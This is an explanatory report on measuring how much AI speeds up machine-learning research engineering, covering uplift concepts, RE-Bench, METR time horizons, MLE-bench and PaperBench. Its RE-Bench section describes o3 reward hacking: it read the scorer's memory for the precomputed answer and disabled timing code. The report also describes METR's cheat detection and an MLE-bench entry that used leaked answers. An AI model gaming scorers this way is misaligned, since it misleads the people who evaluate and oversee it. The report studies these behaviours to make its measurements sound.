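# How much AI speeds up machine-learning research engineering at frontier labs: benchmarks, trials and company figures

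## What research engineers do and what "speeding up AI development" can mean

Research engineering is the practical work of building AI models: writing the code that trains and tests them, running experiments, fixing what breaks and making programs run faster. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now use their models to do much of this work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

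It is hard to say how much this speeds up AI development, partly because people who argue about it are often talking about different quantities. An engineer may write a program eight times faster without producing eight times as much research. A company whose researchers get twice as much done may still not improve its models twice as fast.

### One turn of the research cycle

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about how they spend their days. The interviews were for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. The interviewees said they repeatedly form a hypothesis, build an experiment, run it and read the result.

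Suppose a researcher suspects that a form of attention that needs less compute would work as well as the one the company uses. (Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others.) Choosing this idea over others takes judgement but, it seems, not many hours. Six of the eight interviewees stressed that this choice matters a great deal, because a dull or unimportant topic makes all the later work less valuable.

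The researcher then writes the code, a stage that consists almost entirely of labour. This means rewriting the attention part of the model, adapting the training program, and preparing an evaluation to test whether the new version is any good. The first attempt usually fails, and one interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex method. All eight interviewees described engineering and debugging as important and slow, and for most of them this work was the core of the job.

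Running the experiment requires computing power, or "compute". Training even a reduced version of a model ties up specialised chips, which are expensive and which other teams want too. Someone must also reserve the chips, submit the job and watch for failing machines, and one interviewee painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs for this purpose. But once the run has started, the wait depends on compute, and writing code faster doesn't shorten it.

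Interpreting the result takes labour again. The researcher has to check whether the more efficient attention method really matched the old one or a bug in the evaluation made it look that way. If the result is surprising, the researcher forms and tests a new hypothesis, in a smaller loop inside the main one. If the idea holds up, the team tries it at larger scale, which takes much more compute, and then merges it. Colleagues review the code before it goes into the company's shared codebase, and the team uses the method in the next big training run. According to OpenAI, a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop.

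Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the same work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and the supervision of training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Anthropic thinks that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute, and that people remain better than AI at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

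The steps are harder to separate than that division suggests. One of Owen's interviewees argued that in really new work, writing the code yourself teaches you which decisions the idea requires and where to look when something goes wrong later. If so, a researcher who has a machine write the code will spend some of the saved time understanding it.

### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. To do engineering, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, feeds the output back to it and keeps a memory of what has happened so far. A model and its scaffold together are called an agent. An agent asked to fix a crash might read the error log, edit a file, rerun the program, hit a new error and edit again, for minutes or for many hours, with little or no human input. The same model can do much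 better in one scaffold than in another, so a test score measures the model and scaffold together.

Most such scores come from benchmarks, which are reusable sets of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. In SWE-bench, for example, a model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and succeeds if its fix passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Researchers call a benchmark saturated at that point, because the best models all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them.

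Grading a task requires a clear right answer or at least a metric to improve, and much of a researcher's work has neither. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, contrasts adapting one small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. Doing well on the first kind of task is weak evidence of being able to do the second.

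### Three quantities that go by the same name

Coding speed-up is how many times faster a given piece of code gets written with AI than without it. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 its model Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, which implies an enormous speed-up. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise, so the company gained the value of having fewer errors, which may be far less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

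Researcher uplift corrects for this. It is how many times more useful research output a person produces per day with AI, counting the whole job, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines it through a hypothetical choice in which a company can either keep AI or give it up and have all its staff work X times faster at everything. The uplift is the X at which the company would have no preference. Redwood Research calls this "serial labor acceleration", to distinguish it from the "parallel" kind, in which the company gets X times as many people instead. Ten people have to divide the work and keep each other informed, so a tenfold parallel gain is worth much less than a tenfold serial one.

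People interpret general questions about AI's effect on productivity differently. One person might think of how long this week's tasks would have taken without AI, and another of how much less the team would have achieved. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to distinguish the two in a survey by asking separately about speed and value, defining value as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

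R&D acceleration is how many times faster a company's models improve with AI help than they would without it. It applies to the company as a whole, not to individual employees. It differs from coding speed-up because researchers also do other work and progress depends on more than their work.

### Amdahl's law, and the cost of waiting for chips

Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much faster a whole process gets when only part of it speeds up. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* illustrates it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying the vegetables ready cut reduces the preparation to one minute, which is fifteen times faster, but dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, so the whole recipe is only 1.3 times faster.

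In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 8 times faster, what used to be a day's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of a day, an overall speedup of 1/0.5625, or 1.78 times. Coding is then only a ninth of the remaining time, so making it even faster adds little. Coding 16 times faster would raise the overall speedup to only 1.88, and instant coding would raise it to 2. Making the other half of the job just 1.3 times faster, with coding still 8 times faster, would help more, raising the overall speedup to 2.24.

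Anthropic and OpenAI both describe this effect in their own work. Anthropic found that as its staff pushed more code, human review became a new bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

The formula assumes a fixed set of tasks, but people write more code when coding gets faster. Some of the extra code can replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick variants of an idea instead of thinking hard and running one. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that the ceiling of 2 holds when the non-coding half is a strict bottleneck, meaning that no amount of code can make up for a shortage of other work. The gain can exceed 2 if code can partly replace that work, and it can fall below the formula's estimate if people use the time they save to write code of little use.

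Getting from researcher uplift to R&D acceleration means bringing the chips back in. A lab whose staff work four times faster will have four times as many experiments to run and the same number of chips to run them on. Redwood Research offers a rough conversion, in which the pace of algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to bigger training runs) is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where each term is the multiple of its old level. With labour at 4 and compute unchanged, better methods arrive about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of all AI progress to better methods and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. That gives 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75. A fourfold researcher uplift, which would be extraordinary, thus yields less than a doubling in the pace at which models improve. To reach a doubling the uplift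 would have to be about 5.3.

These exponents are educated guesses. Redwood Research also considers a labour exponent of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. By the same arithmetic, a fourfold uplift would then mean an acceleration of about 1.3 or 2.1 times, respectively.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes an uplift of between 4 and 9. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work, and keeping up the doubled pace for many months might take an uplift of around 10. Redwood Research deliberately left this effect out. Anthropic once put the requirement far higher, at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff were reporting about fourfold gains in a survey, so that would mean an uplift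 of something like 40, which Redwood Research found very hard to believe. Nobody has settled how to convert uplift into pace of progress, so people who agree on how much AI helps researchers can still disagree about how fast the models are improving because of it.

### Why outsiders want the figure

Forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up the work. Redwood Research said that evidence of a true fourfold uplift at Anthropic would cut its median estimate of the time until AI can fully automate coding at a lab from about 4 years to about 1.3 years.

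The companies have also tied safety commitments to how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. For AI that improves AI, one sign of that level is a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, according to the critical essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. The essay argues that years' worth of progress could occur before this threshold was met, and that OpenAI has not defined the terms well enough for anyone to measure it.

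In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What each kind of evidence measures

Thresholds of this sort concern R&D acceleration, which most of the evidence does not measure. Randomised trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, come closest to measuring coding speed-up. Benchmarks, public contests and expert reviews of research by agents show what an agent can do more or less by itself. They measure none of the three quantities, but one can use them to guess which parts of the research cycle an agent might take over.

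In surveys, people estimate their own researcher uplift, or their coding speed-up if the question is loosely worded. Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes, which Redwood Research considers hard to convert into any kind of uplift. The amount of merged code per engineer is more useful, because one can estimate researcher uplift from it with some assumptions about the code's value. Logs of how staff use agents show how much work they delegate and how often the agent succeeds, but not how valuable the work was.

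The direct way to measure R&D acceleration itself is to track how fast a company's successive models improve, then estimate how much of any change in that pace is due to AI help rather than more chips or staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts this from outside the company with access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

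## RE-Bench and other timed tests against human experts

METR's *RE-Bench* compares AI agents with research engineers on seven problems from AI development, giving both the same machine and the same number of hours for each problem. METR released it in November 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The models in the original comparison are now very old, but the human results are still useful because few other tests have timed so many experts on work this close to what labs do.

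### Seven problems, eight hours each

Each RE-Bench problem, or "environment", consists of a machine with GPUs (the chips that train models), a written task, working but mediocre starting code and a program that scores the result.

In one environment, the participant has to get GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to do as well as possible on programming-contest problems in Rust. The participant can't retrain GPT-3.5, so any gain has to come from the software around it. That software might ask the model for several answers to each problem, compile them all, send the error messages back for another try and submit whichever answer passes the most tests. Building this kind of software, called scaffolding, is a large part of how AI companies turn models into products.

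In another task, the participant starts with GPT-2, an even older model that can only continue a text, and must turn it into a useful chatbot through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and is rewarded for good ones. The participant must decide what to reward and keep the training stable. Another model then judges how often the chatbot's answers beat those of two comparison models.

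The other five problems are to speed up a training script without changing what it does, write a fast GPU program, repair a model whose word representations METR has scrambled, predict the best settings for a large training run from much smaller runs, and build a language model without division or exponentials, which ordinary designs rely on.

METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench problems. The experts improved on the starting code in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong solution METR had prepared in 24%.

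### How the scoring works

Some environments measure seconds and others measure prediction error or the share of problems solved. To put them on one scale, METR gives the starting code a score of 0 and its own strong solution, called the reference solution, a score of 1. If s is the raw result of the starting code, r that of the reference solution and y that of the attempt, then

normalised score = (y − s) / (r − s)

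Where the goal is speed, the raw result is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time counts equally. In a made-up example, the starting script takes 256 seconds, the reference solution takes 64 and an engineer gets the script down to 128. Their base-2 logarithms are 8, 6 and 7, so the engineer scores (7 − 8) / (6 − 8) = 0.5. A script that ran in 32 seconds would score 1.5. The scale has no upper limit, and a score of 1 means only that the result matched METR's reference solution.

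Agents and people can both split a time budget across several attempts. An agent with eight hours might make one long attempt, four two-hour attempts or sixteen half-hour attempts. METR counts only the best-scoring attempt, a method called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. For people, a 32-hour budget meant the best of four eight-hour attempts.

Repeated attempts can help a lot. If a half-hour attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding a good solution, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts finds one is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. But that assumes the attempts are independent. If a good solution depends on an idea the model never generates, all sixteen attempts will fail.

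### Why agents won at two hours and people at 32

With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR ran these agents on models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. They also started with considerable knowledge of most of the topics, and one of them wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. But a person opening an unfamiliar codebase may spend most of the first two hours reading it and getting the first experiment to run, so the agents' fourfold lead is less impressive than it sounds.

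Over a full day, the experts benefited from their reading. They learned from their failed experiments and built on what worked, while the agents tended to stick with a wrong assumption even when the results contradicted it. The agents mostly used extra time to make more attempts of the same kind.

The 32-hour comparison also favours people because the best of four human attempts draws on several experts, who have different specialities and will try different things, while an agent's attempts all come from the same model. Some of the human advantage at 32 hours may therefore reflect this variety rather than persistence.

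### Near the ceiling

Later models have nearly saturated RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects pass rates from METR's published run logs. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9% of the time and o1-preview about 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 38% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, passed 97% of the time, consistent with 38 passes in 39 runs.

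These rates are not comparable with the 2024 scores. METR converted each run's score to a pass or fail for its logs, so two models with the same pass rate could differ widely on the original scale. The rates also average over single runs, whereas the 2024 comparison kept the best of several. A model that usually fails but occasionally scores very high would look much better if only its best run counted. The pass rates do not show how Opus 4.6 would do against experts who had 32 hours.

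There are also only seven problems, so always failing one of them lowers a model's pass rate by about 14 percentage points. This may partly explain why some models rank in an unexpected order. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model built for coding, passed only 25% of the time, less than GPT-5.

At 97% the benchmark is saturated, because the remaining three points are too few to tell whether a higher-scoring model is better or just lucky. Benchmarks can also saturate well below 100% because, as Anthropic points out, they often contain ambiguous or unsolvable questions. A saturated benchmark still shows that models have reached a certain level.

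### Cheating on the score

An agent that can test its work against a scoring program can also exploit faults in that program, which METR calls reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, but in under 1% of its runs on HCAST, another METR collection of tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because the agent can read the scoring code in RE-Bench. In one run, o3 was asked to write a fast GPU program. It searched the memory of the running scoring program, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing mechanism.

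Best-of-k makes this worse because it keeps only the highest score, which cheating can produce. If an agent cheats successfully in one run in twenty, a set of sixteen runs has a 56% chance of containing at least one such run, and that run may well set the result.

METR now uses keyword searches and language models to look for cheating, then several people check the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. For GPT-5, it also had an AI system review the model's reasoning. This turned up many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The published rates therefore depend partly on how well METR catches cheating. Cheats that reviewers miss raise a model's score, and a capable model that cheats often can get a low score.

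### Anthropic's code-optimisation test

One way to avoid saturation is to use a score with no upper limit. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives that model code that trains a small AI model. The new model's task is to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

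On RE-Bench's logarithmic scale, with the human's result as the reference solution, Opus 4 would score about 0.8 and Mythos Preview about 2.85. In less than a year, Anthropic's best model went from slightly below the human result to far above it on this kind of work. Anthropic gives only one human reference point, so these figures don't show how far a person would get in a week. With more time, people might find much more than a fourfold gain.

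Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world training speed-up, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Removing all the waste from a program makes it 50 times faster if it was wasting 98% of its running time, but only 1.25 times faster if it was wasting 20%. Code that expert engineers have already tuned for large training runs, where wasted time is expensive, is presumably much closer to the second case.

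Anthropic considers the comparison between models on identical code more informative than the speedup multiple. But that comparison shows improvement at only one step of the research cycle. Someone else had already chosen the program, the goal and the correctness checks, and the model could check whether a change had helped by timing the program.

### Time horizons

A speed-up on one program is hard to compare with results on other tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed a measure that applies across many tasks, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people with relevant expertise, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, they combined RE-Bench with HCAST and 66 shorter tasks and timed such people on them.

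METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a task's length. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

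The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, which comes to about a thousand runs for one model. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

chance of success / chance of failure = (h / t)^k

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the two chances are equal, hence 50%. Take an agent with a horizon of eight hours, and let k be 1. On a two-hour task the ratio is 4, so the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and its "80% time horizon" is therefore two hours. On a 32-hour task it succeeds 20% of the time.

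A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work by itself. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. Even at an agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

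The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares its two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An engineer who has worked on the same training code for years might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do what that engineer does in eight hours.

### Why long tasks are hard to calibrate

According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take them 12 hours. Over that period, the time it took for this task length to double fell from about seven months to about four.

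Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts predicting in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, held by Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

But the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50% success, and to locate it METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. Once a model passes most of those, the crossing point lies beyond nearly all of the data, and the estimate depends on the shape of curve METR chose to fit. By May,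 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours.

Small choices in the analysis matter more in this range. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. Many would fail or give up, and it isn't clear how to count their attempts. METR's average leaves failed attempts out, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are if the people who finish tend to be the fast ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises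 the time horizons by 28–47%.

The same reanalysis estimated that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be about 5 hours or about 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same, so the doubling time does not change. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, the trend itself could be off, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

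How long a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons thus took less improvement in the models than the chart suggests. This doesn't apply to the more recent growth, which has been in the range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

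### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. METR again relates models' success to how long a task takes a person, but the suite now includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

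*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that their time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year. Forty hours was the upper end of what Cotra had thought likely for the end of 2026.

The new suite has tasks long enough to challenge current models, but METR has to estimate how long most of them would take a person. "About a working week" is therefore a rough figure, though there is little doubt that the models have improved a great deal.

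MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion for work that a computer can check. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. The original program defines a good result, so the agent doesn't have to work out what one would look like.

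Agents did much worse when METR tested judgement. In one new task, models had to design an evaluation that METR's researchers could use in their own work, and the staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their judgement is improving too. According to Faisal, METR rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But METR has too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly models will keep improving.

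Training may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check millions of attempts, as it can in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Most timed tests also need automatic checking, so they tend to sample the kind of work that models have practised most.

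The timed tests are good evidence that an agent given a slow program, a fixed goal and a reliable score can do in hours what would take an engineer days. Labs have plenty of such work, but an agent that can do it may still be of little help to a team that doesn't know which experiment to run or whether its measurement is sound. We can't infer from a longer time horizon on checkable tasks how much agents' usefulness to such a team has changed.

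The gap between benchmark results and real work can be large even in everyday engineering. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate how long a real-world task can be before models succeed less than 80% of the time. Naam's estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave lengths 41 and 33 times greater, respectively. Some gap is to be expected because real requests are often vague and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. The standard of success also differs, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. The same problem appears when experts review agents' research.

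## MLE-bench and PaperBench: Kaggle competitions and paper replication

For RE-Bench, METR had to recruit and time its own experts. OpenAI used existing human results from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants build a model that makes predictions from a dataset, and Kaggle ranks them by how good the predictions are. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned 75 finished contests into a test for AI agents. Six months later, OpenAI released PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate the experiments in a published research paper.

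### How an agent wins a medal

The contests include spotting insults in online comments, predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines break down and reading ancient scrolls. Chan and colleagues picked the 75 contests from 586 that they screened by hand. They estimated that, not counting the time a model takes to train, an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of them and would need more than ten hours for 15.

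An agent gets the contest's description, the data and a machine with one GPU, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the answers to a contest's final test secret, so in most cases Chan and colleagues made a new test from the public training data, usually by holding back a tenth of it. They score the agent's predictions on that test and look up where that score would have ranked on the contest's final leaderboard.

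Medals follow Kaggle's own rules. At least a bronze goes to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 teams in contests with 250 to 999, and the top 10% in contests with 1,000 or more. A bronze can therefore mean beating anywhere from 60% to 90% of the field. An agent's overall result is the share of its attempts that earn any medal. This would be a demanding standard for people, since only nine had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle contests by October 2024.

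When MLE-bench launched, the best agent won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. It ran OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests that keeps prompting the model to improve its solution. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, won a medal in 8.7% of its attempts in AIDE but only 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose scaffolds, where it tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes.

With eight attempts at each contest, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests, double its single-attempt rate of 16.9%. If every attempt at every contest had an independent 16.9% chance of a medal, the figure would have been 77%, so the agent's medals evidently came mostly from the same third or so of the contests. To benefit from the extra attempts, someone would also have to know which of the eight solutions to submit.

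Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 helped less, raising its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it.

### Leaderboards and timed experts

METR knows how long its experts worked, but Kaggle leaderboards don't record how long entrants worked. Entrants often have weeks or months, and presumably some use all of that time while others submit once and stop. Without knowing how long an engineer would need to earn a given medal, we can't convert a medal rate into hours saved.

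Agents have an advantage over the original entrants in older contests, such as a 2013 one on recognising whale calls in recordings, because they can start from methods that did not exist then. But Kaggle entrants can often submit several times a day and see a score each time, whereas the agents in MLE-bench could only check that their file had the right format. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

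### Later scores, and a contest about pizza

Scores on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* rose quickly, according to the leaderboard published with its code. In February 2026, MLEvolve, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, won medals in 61.3% of attempts with only 12 hours per contest. It won medals in 80% of attempts at the easiest contests and 42% at the hardest.

The highest score on MLE-bench, 77.8%, belongs to Disarray, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI marks it as having used leaked test answers. In one contest, the goal is to predict whether a request for free pizza succeeded, and the data include the name of the person who gave the pizza, if known. OpenAI lists three other contests with similar leaks. Four contests out of 75 can add at most 5.3 percentage points, so Disarray would still have scored about 72% without them, unless it also exploited leaks that OpenAI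 hasn't listed. OpenAI has put off fixing the faulty contests until a second version of the benchmark, because changing them now would invalidate the scores already on the leaderboard.

Much of the rise came from better scaffolds. Famou-Agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 43.6% in October 2025, and its next version scored 59.6% in December with the same model. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports similarly large differences between scaffolds and argues that these gains depend on the particular scaffold and don't make the model itself a better engineer. The source of the gain may not matter to a company that wants the work done, unless the scaffold only suits Kaggle competitions.

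*ReX-MLE* (Kenia et al., 2026) tested several AI agents on medical-imaging contests, and most of their submissions ranked in the 0th percentile of human experts. One of those agents, R&D-Agent, wins medals in 35% of its attempts on MLE-bench when it runs on GPT-5. Kenia et al. attribute the poor medical-imaging results to gaps in both specialist knowledge and engineering.

Another criticism of *MLE-bench*, from *FML-bench* (2025), is that its emphasis on data pipelines, managing experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning. This matters less for research engineering, since pipelines and long training runs are a large part of that job. A more serious limitation is that Kaggle supplies a clear question, clean data and a fixed way of scoring. Chan and colleagues concede this, and note that in real AI research, working out what data and what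 measure to use is often part of the problem.

### Rebuilding a paper from its text

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers that earned a talk or a special mention at ICML 2024. An agent gets the text of one paper and some clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code for the experiments, and a script that runs everything, from scratch and without looking at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues then run that script on a fresh machine to tell real results from numbers the agent has copied out of the paper.

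PaperBench has a rubric for each paper, written with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. Each rubric is a tree that splits the whole replication into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items. The judge passes or fails each item based on whether the code for a step looks correct, whether the step ran, or whether the result matches the paper's.

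Every requirement has a weight, which reflects how important it is compared with the others in the same group. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Take a made-up paper about a cheaper form of attention, with a rubric of three branches:

| Branch | Weight | What the agent achieves | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the new attention method | 2 | Passes 3 of 4 equally weighted code items | 0.75 |
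| Compare it with ordinary attention | 3 | Writes the code and runs it (weight 1 each), but the results don't match the paper's (weight 2) | 0.5 |
| Test it on long documents | 1 | Doesn't attempt it | 0 |

replication score = (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.5

The agent scores 50% without having reproduced any of the paper's findings. PaperBench gives partial credit so that small improvements between models are visible. This attempt may give a researcher half of the code, but it doesn't show whether the more efficient attention method works.

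### The AI judge

Experts took tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues use a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. It grades one item at a time, using the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files from the agent's work. Grading each attempt costs about $66.

PaperBench checked its judge against hand-graded attempts at five papers. The judge's verdict matched the human one on about 83% of items. Its F1 score, which both wrong passes and wrong fails lower, was also 0.83, while random guessing would get 0.49.

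So the judge gets about one item in six wrong, and averaging over hundreds of items doesn't remove all of the error. Suppose it errs on 17% of items, whether they deserve a pass or a fail. An attempt that deserves 20% would then score 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.17, or about 30%, while one that deserves 80% would score about 70%, so the gap between weak and strong agents would look smaller than it is. The real judge evidently passes bad work less often than this, since one agent scored only 2.6%, but it may still score good work too low.

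Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the judge is less accurate than an expert and may grade the same attempt differently on another run. They expect judges to improve as models do, and suggest testing judges on submissions designed to fool them. Such tests seem important because agents often cheat when they can see how the scoring works, although PaperBench doesn't show them the rubric.

### Agents against machine-learning PhDs

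At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. All the models except Claude often stopped early, either declaring the work finished or reporting a problem they couldn't solve. With a second scaffold that did not allow them to stop early, o1's score rose to 24.4% and Claude's fell to 16.1%.

For a human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, and collected three attempts at replicating each of four papers. On three of those papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, against 26.6% for o1. o1 was well ahead in the first few hours but barely improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. Experts also overtook agents on RE-Bench, though sooner.

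The comparison somewhat favored the people, who could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Starace and colleagues also continued only the best of the three human attempts at each paper after the first week, whereas they averaged o1's runs. Even so, the people were far from fully replicating the papers after the equivalent of six working days, so a low score on PaperBench is not in itself a sign of incompetence.

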